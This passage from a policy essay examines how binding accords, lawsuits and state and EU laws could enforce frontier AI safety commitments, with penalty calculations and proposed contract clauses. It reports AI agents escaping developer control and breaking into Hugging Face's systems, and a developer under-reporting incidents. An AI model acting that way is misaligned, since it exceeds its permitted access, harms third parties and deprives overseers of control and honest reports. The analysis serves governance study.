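**Large customers.** Oil companies made independent tanker owners join TOVALOP by refusing to hire ships outside it. There were few oil companies and many shipowners, whereas a few AI developers sell to a very large number of customers, and no single customer matters nearly as much to a developer as an oil company did to a small shipowner. Businesses can switch between the leading models, so a developer that leaked its customers' data would probably lose some of them. They have much less reason to leave over a danger to other people, especially if the developer's model is the best available. A customer that is also a paid partner, as Accenture is, also has a stake in the developer's success.

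**Cloud and chip suppliers** have, on paper, the strongest private means of punishing a breach, because a company that lost its computing power would have to stop almost at once. In practice, the suppliers earn money from the companies they would have to punish. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. Google also designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so no cloud supplier could cut it off. Nvidia signed the 2026 White House accord as one of the companies that agreed to police themselves. Suppliers that agreed among themselves to cut off a developer would also risk an antitrust suit over a group boycott. A government can restrict computing power without that risk, and American export controls already limit which countries can buy the most advanced chips.

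**Insurers.** The nuclear industry's mutual insurer charges a plant more for a bad INPO grade, and tanker owners could not have kept TOVALOP's promises without their insurers. These insurers had influence because owners needed cover. None of the main AI laws requires developers to insure against a catastrophe, so insurers probably could not do much until such insurance was compulsory. Even then, they would struggle to price a risk with almost no history of claims, and a catastrophe could exceed any policy.

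**Investors.** Barnett and King found that a chemical company typically lost 1.4% of its value in the days after an accident. Gyges describes Anthropic as worth $1 trillion, so a fall of that size would cost it about $14 billion, far more than any regulator is likely to charge. But investors in the chemical industry reacted to accidents, not to missed inspections or broken promises, and they gain when a company takes risks that pay off. They may be most useful indirectly, because once a company sells securities to the public, a false statement about safety can lead to a securities lawsuit.

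**Government buyers.** A government can hurt an AI company by refusing to buy from it, but in the clearest case so far, the US government did so because the company had insisted on limits. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that its models would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September 2026 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). An accord that relied on government purchasing would therefore depend heavily on who held office.

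### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

Courts are the route that outsiders have actually used. On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and that the Hugging Face attack broke California's computer crime law. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order to prevent a repeat. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit.

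LASST can rely on a California law that took effect in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. That argument might otherwise have been OpenAI's best defense. But LASST is not the victim, and the computer crime statute gives the right to sue to the owner of the computers, so LASST may have trouble showing that it can bring the case at all.

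The victim's own claim for damages might be small. According to Hugging Face, the agents opened five customers' datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or software packages. Ordinary damages compensate for harm that has happened, so they are small when a dangerous lapse causes little harm and may be too large to pay when it causes a catastrophe.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not have to prove that he was harmed. On 16 November he sued OpenAI's operating company and its parent foundation, alleging that they misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. According to the complaint, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office argued in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not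 have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, hand over the profits it made from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack. According to the complaint, Bonta's office served a subpoena in September and OpenAI answered mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents, which suggests that investigators can get little without an inspector on the premises.

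### The laws that already bind

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since 1 January 2026, makes safety frameworks enforceable by requiring large developers to publish one and comply with it. But each company writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees in safety roles who report serious dangers, including to the authorities. Only the attorney general can seek fines under the act.

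New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). These developers must register with the state, publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The public cannot obtain the reports through the state's public records law. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). In November, the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

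Illinois has passed a similar law, which takes effect in 2027. All three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Because New York's reports will be confidential, Narayan (2026) proposes passing them to other states through a system that financial regulators already use (*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*).

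The state laws have a large gap in what companies must report. New York counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably not have met that test.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this, and a company that does not follow it must show that it complies some other way. Signatories promise to bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and to report incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security,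 and Meta refused to sign.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Businesses that build products on a model may complain to the Commission about its developer.

| Law | Applies from | How soon companies must report incidents | Largest fine | Who enforces it |
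|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

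These laws are strongest on the last of the four requirements for a binding commitment, a forum whose decisions courts enforce. California and New York do not send inspectors into companies, so their enforcers depend heavily on what companies report. Only the EU has both an inspector the company did not choose and the power to act on what the inspector finds. The auditors promised under the 2026 White House accord will work for the companies they audit, as classification societies work for shipowners.

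### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose that a company cares only about money. A penalty deters it from a breach if

p × D > G,

where p is the chance that somebody detects and punishes the breach, D is the cost of the penalty, and G is what the company gains by the breach.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to the securities filing that Fortune reported in November. A company with that revenue earns about $5.67 billion a month. If it skipped a promised safety test to release a model early, and this raised one month's revenue by 10%, G would be about $0.57 billion. If the chance of detection and punishment were one half, D would have to exceed $0.57 billion ÷ 0.5, or about $1.1 billion.

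The revenue is a real figure, but the 10% and the one half are assumptions. The result is proportional to the 10% and inversely proportional to the one half. G is too high if the extra revenue brings extra costs, as it would for a company that pays for computing each time a customer uses its model. It is too low if customers who come for the early release stay for years.

The evidence suggests that p is low. OpenAI had published about a third of the incidents it later admitted to investigators. If a breach had the same chance of being discovered, D would have to exceed $1.7 billion. An embedded inspector who raised p to 0.9 would lower that minimum to about $630 million. Inspection and punishment can partly substitute for each other, which is a good argument for paying for inspectors when large fines are politically infeasible.

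| Penalty | Amount | Share of the $1.1 billion needed at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The second Bangladesh Accord settlement, 2018 | $2.3 million | 0.2% |
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 0.1% |
| One repeat violation of the RAISE Act | $3 million | 0.3% |
| California's suit, if each of 80 incidents is one violation by each of two defendants | $400,000 | 0.04% |
| EU maximum, on revenue of $68 billion a year | $2.0 billion | 180% |
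| EU maximum, on revenue of $5.6 billion a year | $168 million | 15% |

The state fines are far too small to matter in this example unless a court counts a great many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court did so when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual marketing messages about its pelvic mesh implants. At $2,500 each, Bonta would need about 450,000 violations to reach $1.1 billion. Making OpenAI give up its profits would take away G, but that would still not be enough to deter a breach when the chance of detection is below one, because the company keeps the gain whenever nobody notices.

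The two EU rows differ because the law bases the maximum fine on the previous year's revenue. Four quarters at $17 billion make $68 billion, and a fine of 3% of that would deter the breach if the chance of detection and a maximum fine was above about 28%. But Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or $5.6 billion over four such quarters. A fast-growing company may therefore face a fine based on a year when it was much smaller, though the gap narrows if the Commission is slow to decide.

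The garment settlement was about one five-hundredth of what the AI example requires, but it may have been large enough in its own setting. The brand paid about $13,000 per factory for repairs, and the most it could have saved by refusing was also small compared with AI revenue. The accord penalized factories through the loss of orders from more than 200 brands, which could close a business, and never through fines.

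An AI company could suffer something similar if an authority stopped it from selling. A company with sales of $17 billion a quarter would lose about $1.1 billion in six days, as much as the penalty in the example. Port inspectors put the same pressure on shipowners, and at least one regulator has used it on an AI company. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks.

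## When to sign an AI accord, and on what terms

A fine or a ban on sales deters a company only if somebody has the power to impose it. Legislatures can create that power, and so can companies, by signing a contract that outsiders can enforce, as the clothing brands did after Rana Plaza. Frontier AI companies could sign one now, or wait until a disaster makes it harder to refuse. People who work on AI policy call a harmful incident short of catastrophe a "warning shot", and they disagree about whether to count on one.

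### The case for signing before a disaster

The most serious argument against waiting is that nobody may recover from the first disaster. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to frontier AI development, and a page on its website, *Will there be warning shots?*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that people could survive and learn from. On this view, any disaster people did survive would come from a weaker system, and they might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a deadly pathogen, AI companies might reply that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

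That argument assumes a contested picture of how a catastrophe would happen. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that progress towards powerful AI may be slow or uneven, which would leave more room for smaller failures first, though it does not claim that a prominent one is likely. But the case for signing early requires only a real chance that the first large accident is one that no agreement can repair.

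Even a survivable disaster may not lead to action. *Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer* lists eight conditions for a useful warning shot. It has to be likely enough to happen, early enough to leave time for a response, vivid, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI and turn against its further development, and a workable policy has to be ready.

An engineered pandemic would be vivid, but investigators might never establish that AI had helped cause it. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have since bought surprisingly little protection against the next pandemic. People could blame AI more easily for a cyberattack on a power grid, but the likely response would be to buy more AI for defence.

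Several incidents in the nine months before the Hugging Face attack had little effect on policy. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool to automate 80 to 90% of the work in several successful operations. Congress responded with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, which drew even less attention. The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, soon brought letters from a congressional subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general.

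The newsletter's explanation is that the Hugging Face case made a good story and that OpenAI stressed its importance. This is a guess based on a handful of cases, and the attack was also more serious in some respects. If the guess is right, companies partly control whether an incident opens a policy window, because they choose how prominently to announce it.

Policy windows also close quickly. The one that opened in July 2026 had produced only the 2026 White House accord by the end of September, which no outsider can enforce. Two dates in early 2027 may offer another chance to propose something stronger. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The 120-day period described in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026)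 ends around 12 February if it began with the task force's first meeting.

### The case that companies sign only afterwards

The garment industry is the best evidence on the other side. The 2012 draft had only two signatories before Rana Plaza, and 37 companies signed a very similar text within three weeks of the collapse. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that people and institutions tend not to act on a known danger until a single event forces them to, and gives the Soviet launch of Sputnik as an example. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but as Felstead notes, no company paused.

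The garment industry's history supports campaigning for a binding AI accord now more than it supports waiting for a disaster, because the unions' earlier drafting and negotiating probably made the quick agreement after Rana Plaza possible. The argument for waiting is that the same effort would achieve more after a disaster. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025) calls it a fantasy that smaller disasters will easily bring people round to safety advocates' proposals.

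Companies have also signed binding terms without a recent disaster when they feared something else, as American clothing jobbers and the shipowners behind STOPIA did. AI companies now face lawsuits. In September Anthropic told prospective investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to a Reuters report cited by Duball. A contract with known duties might appeal to a company facing such claims, although it would not stop people outside the contract from suing.

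A better reason to wait is that a disaster can show what an accord should require, whereas an accord written earlier may set the wrong rules. But this works only if people can find out what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable causes to particular wires, materials and cabin conditions, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI companies cannot do the same because they don't understand why their models misbehave, so they retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. That overstates the difficulty for incidents like the Hugging Face attack, where investigators can at least reconstruct how the agents got out. Still, the argument suggests that inspectors and complete logs should be in place before a disaster happens.

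### Comparing the two choices with numbers

A simple model shows what someone has to believe to prefer waiting. Suppose the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is constant. An accord signed now removes a share s of that risk for T years, so its benefit is

s × T.

If the companies wait, there is a chance w that a usable disaster happens at year t and leads to a stronger accord, which removes a share S of the risk for the remaining years. The expected benefit of waiting is

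w × S × (T − t).

Take T = 5, t = 2, w = 0.4 and S = 0.6. Waiting then removes 0.4 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.72, or 72% of one year's risk, on average. Signing now removes more only if 5s exceeds 0.72, which requires s above 0.144. An accord that removed 15% of the risk at once would therefore be slightly better than a 40% chance of removing 60% of it two years later.

These inputs are illustrative, and w = 0.4 is a high estimate that favors waiting. The disaster has to happen, people have to be able to recover from it and blame AI for it, and companies then have to sign. If these three steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 74% for w to reach 0.4. In the Bangladeshi garment industry, at most one major disaster in six led directly to a binding agreement that took effect.

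| Change to the example | Smallest s at which signing now wins |
|---|---|
| None | 0.144 |
| A usable disaster is certain (w = 1) | 0.36 |
| One chance in six, as in Bangladesh | 0.06 |
| The disaster comes in year 4 instead of year 2 | 0.048 |
| The later accord removes 90% of the risk | 0.216 |
| The yearly risk doubles every year | 0.217 |

The last row matters most for AI. If models become more dangerous each year, waiting to sign gives up the years when an accord matters least, so an accord signed now has to achieve more to be worth it.

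The model leaves out the harm done by the disaster itself. That omission favours waiting, because a good accord might have prevented the disaster. The model also treats the two accords as alternatives, although companies that sign a weak accord now can still sign a stronger one later. If w′ is the chance of a stronger accord when a weaker one already exists, the benefit of signing now becomes

s × T + w′ × (S − s) × (T − t).

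With s = 0.1, below the threshold of 0.144, and w′ unchanged at 0.4, signing now gives 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, against 0.72 for waiting. If the weak accord does not affect the chance of a strong one, signing now is better for any s above zero. With s = 0.1, waiting is better only if the weak accord cuts that chance from 0.4 to below about 0.15.

That could happen. Walmart joined the Alliance instead of the Bangladesh Accord in 2013 and still had not joined the International Accord in 2026, though it had resisted binding terms before the Alliance existed. Responsible Care, however, did not stop Congress from passing stricter laws. A weak accord could also lower w′ by preventing the disaster, which would be a success even though it appears as a loss in the formula. The evidence therefore favours signing early if the first accord removes some risk and does not make a stronger one much harder to get.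 An accord like Responsible Care, which did not reduce the average member's pollution, might fail the first condition.

### A text that takes effect later

Companies could take a middle course between signing now and waiting by agreeing on a text now that takes effect only after specified events. The trigger could be a certain number of signatories, an incident, or both.

A signature threshold like TOVALOP's protects the first company to sign, but the drafters have to decide which companies count toward it. Requiring the signatures of named leading companies would ensure that the accord covers them, but any of them could then block it, much as Gap's withdrawal stalled the 2012 garment agreement. A threshold based on a share of the computing power used to train frontier models would avoid a veto, but companies would have to disclose figures they now keep private.

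With an incident trigger, companies sign before they know whose model will cause the incident, so each can support a fair rule without admitting that its own model is the dangerous one. The trigger also removes the argument about whether an event was serious enough, as long as the text defines the event well.

Existing definitions of an AI incident that needs an international response do not inspire much confidence. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops an eight-step procedure for identifying such incidents and tests it on ten real and constructed cases. The procedure escalated five, issued a lesser alert for two and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. It worked well on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but had trouble with near misses and harm that builds up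 gradually.

Existing laws leave gaps in incident reporting. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The act requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death, injury or property damage, but a developer may know about a theft and never learn what the thief does with the weights. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of the twenty jurisdictions.

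Gomez and colleagues propose triggers that don't depend on proven harm. Public health already uses such triggers. World Health Organization rules, for example, require even a single case of smallpox to be reported. The proposed triggers for AI are that a model has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that someone has taken a model's weights without permission, or that a developer has lost control of a model. If a company had signed an accord with the loss-of-control trigger in January 2026, its terms would have taken effect by July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

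But OpenAI's test agents alone would reportedly have set off a trigger that sensitive more than 80 times, so an accord triggered by any loss of control would apply immediately. A narrower trigger, such as a model entering an outside organisation's systems, would exclude most test failures but still cover the attack on Hugging Face.

Companies should not decide for themselves whether the trigger has been met. OpenAI promises in its policy that if it develops a model with "critical" capabilities, it will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued in July that the Hugging Face attack seemed to meet the policy's description of such a capability, because the models had found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI did not respond when the reporter asked whether the attack met that description, though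 it had told Fortune that it was conducting a thorough review.

Companies have a reason not to report an incident if the report brings expensive duties into force. The inspection and reporting duties should therefore begin as soon as enough companies have signed, so that inspectors can read the logs before an incident. More expensive duties, such as extra safeguards or a delayed release, could take effect after one. Companies would still need protection from antitrust law to pause jointly.

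### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies already make conditional promises without a shared agreement. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Felstead, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a narrower version, which it calls competitor-contingent commitments. The reasoning behind such promises is sound, because if one company pauses and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

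The simplest way for conditional promises to fail is for nobody to move first. Suppose two companies each promise to hold back a dangerous model if the other does. If neither holds back, both have kept their word, but the arrangement has achieved nothing.

Accords also fail when companies cannot see what the others are doing or agree on the danger. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players avoid a shared disaster only if they contribute enough in total. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who would prefer to cooperate. AI companies face the same uncertainty, as the disagreement between METR and Anthropic over an early-warning threshold showed.

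A third failure is that the condition can lower standards. Mengesha points out that a clause that lets a company drop safeguards when a rival lacks them relaxes its commitments, even though the clause is transparent. Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned in its policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

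A signature threshold solves the first problem, because a company can sign without acting first and all signatories become bound on the same day. A shared inspector reduces the second by telling each company whether the others are complying, without revealing their secrets. For the third, the accord can prohibit companies from lowering a safeguard until the inspector confirms that the stated condition has occurred.

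Mengesha proposes a looser alternative. Companies, cloud providers and governments would file plans with a public authority, stating what they would do in given scenarios, and some would post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. The registry could work before anyone agreed on common rules, and it would show where the plans conflict. But each company would choose its own plan, so companies that made cautious promises would be at a disadvantage to those that made vague ones, unless the authority could reject a plan.

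### The accord clause by clause

The garment and oil companies' agreements contain tested wording for most of what an AI accord would need. The main exceptions are the incident trigger and the deposit.

| Clause | Possible term | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Companies on one side; on the other, a few named public bodies, nonprofits and staff organisations | Unions in the Bangladesh Accord |
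| Obligations | Set tests before release, dated repairs, complete logs, incident reports within 72 hours | Repair timetables in the Bangladesh Accord; TOVALOP's fixed promise to pay |
| Inspector | A chief inspector hired by a committee on which companies hold half the votes, with a neutral chair | The Bangladesh Accord |
| Publication | Findings public; the inspector decides on redactions; regulators may read everything | The Bangladesh Accord's factory reports; INPO's reports, open to federal inspectors |
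| Complaints | A committee decision in 21 days, then arbitration under a named law, seat and set of rules | The Bangladesh agreements of 2013 and 2018 |
| Penalties | A deposit that a company forfeits for a proven breach | None in force; Mengesha's proposed bonds |
| Funding | Fees in proportion to revenue, paid into a common budget | CRISTAL; the Bangladesh Accord |
| Newcomers | Open to any developer on the same terms, with lower fees for small ones | The Bangladesh Accord's growth from 37 companies to 220 |
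| Exit and renewal | Three-year terms that renew automatically; six months' notice; leavers still answer for earlier breaches | The 2023 garment agreements; CRISTAL |

**Parties.** The main objection is that no one clearly speaks for the public the way unions spoke for garment workers. A government institute might stop complaining under an unfriendly administration, and a nonprofit might depend on the companies' donors. Naming several complainants would make it harder to silence them all. They would not all need to negotiate or sign the accord. STOPIA, for example, gives the 1992 Fund an enforceable right although the Fund never signed it.

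A rule precise enough for an arbitrator to apply may be wrong within a year, as Karnofsky warned about rigid promises. The contract could keep lasting duties in its main text and list the tests in an annex that the committee revises every six months. Companies would hold only half the committee's votes, so they could not weaken the tests by themselves. No annex can yet define a safe model, so the early accord should probably promise testing, security and honest reporting instead of a level of safety.

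Very few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the AI companies or have friends there. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had the same difficulty finding inspectors and borrowed staff from one utility to inspect another. Rival AI companies would be unlikely to let each other's engineers in, so the accord would have to train and pay its own inspectors. Paying them from a common budget would at least stop a company from dismissing an inspector for an unwelcome finding.

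Companies would object that publishing inspection reports helps rivals and thieves. Letting the inspector decide what to redact would not remove that risk, but it would take the decision away from the company with something to hide. The voluntary framework of August 2026, by contrast, remained secret. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported complaints from smaller developers, who had not been given the rules their larger competitors had agreed to.

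The drafters of an AI accord could avoid the gaps that the first garment arbitrations exposed by specifying from the start that arbitration will take place in The Hague, under Dutch law and the UNCITRAL rules. They could also state that a tied committee vote on a complaint counts as a refusal, which the complainant can appeal. Companies would fear a stream of hostile cases, but the short list of complainants would limit that, and an arbitrator could make a party that brought a frivolous case pay for it. Some complainants might be unable to afford a case at all. The garment unions had free lawyers, but AI complainants may not, so the common budget should cover their reasonable costs.

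In the earlier example of a skipped safety test, a penalty had to exceed about $1.1 billion to deter a very large company. Few boards would hand over a deposit that large before a disaster. American courts also generally refuse to enforce contract penalties far above any likely loss. Dutch law accepts such penalties but lets courts reduce excessive ones. A smaller deposit, combined with publication of the breach, is more realistic, but it would deter minor breaches better than serious ones.

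The largest companies would pay most of the budget and could threaten to leave. If one did leave, the six months' notice and a reserve equal to a year's costs would reduce the disruption. Companies that pay more should not get more votes.

**Newcomers.** Officials have already accused the leading companies of "moat-digging", and an expensive accord would lend that accusation some credibility. Anthropic accepts in its policy that any scheme should spare smaller developers unnecessary work. An accord could do this by applying its heavy duties only once a company's model reaches a stated capability. Buyers could also bring in new members. In 2013, Alford proposed that universities and other large buyers require clothing companies to sign. Governments and banks could require the same of their AI suppliers, though they would hesitate if the best model came from a company outside the accord.

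**Exit and renewal.** Three years is a long time in AI, and a shorter term would let the parties correct mistakes sooner. But it would also give companies more chances to leave, and the garment brands tried to retreat from their promises when their contract came up for renewal in 2021. Automatic renewal puts the burden on the company that wants to leave. The accord could also end when a law with equally strong duties takes effect, as TOVALOP did once the treaties had replaced it.

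### Companies abroad and openly released models

Every clause binds only the companies that sign. A developer in China might stay out and release a comparable model while American signatories were still fixing theirs. Some foreign companies might join, since Zhipu.ai and Mistral AI signed the Seoul commitments, but those commitments had no penalties. Signing a contract that lets a foreign inspector read training logs is a much larger step, and the companies' governments might forbid it.

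Only governments have much leverage over developers outside the accord. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that countries without certified rules for frontier AI should not be able to import the most advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of these chips, and at many steps in their supply chain only one to three companies make what is needed. The plan depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress, and Belfield accepts that such institutions may take years or decades to build. In the meantime, a signatory could ask the inspector for relief if an outsider released an equally dangerous model. The inspector should lift only the duties that the release made pointless, such as withholding a capability that anyone can now download, and should keep the security and reporting duties in force.

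Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, run them without the developer's filters and alter them. Remediation worked on factories because the buildings stayed where they were, but it is impossible for a model released this way. An accord would therefore have to require the inspector's tests before the weights go out and treat the release as permanent. Supporters of open models would reply that defenders need them too, and the Hugging Face attack is their best recent example. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that a Chinese open model helped with the defence after an American model had broken in. The accord should therefore leave most open releases alone and apply the permanent-release rule only to models that cross one of its danger thresholds. That would protect defenders' access to ordinary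 models, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model released by a company that had never signed.
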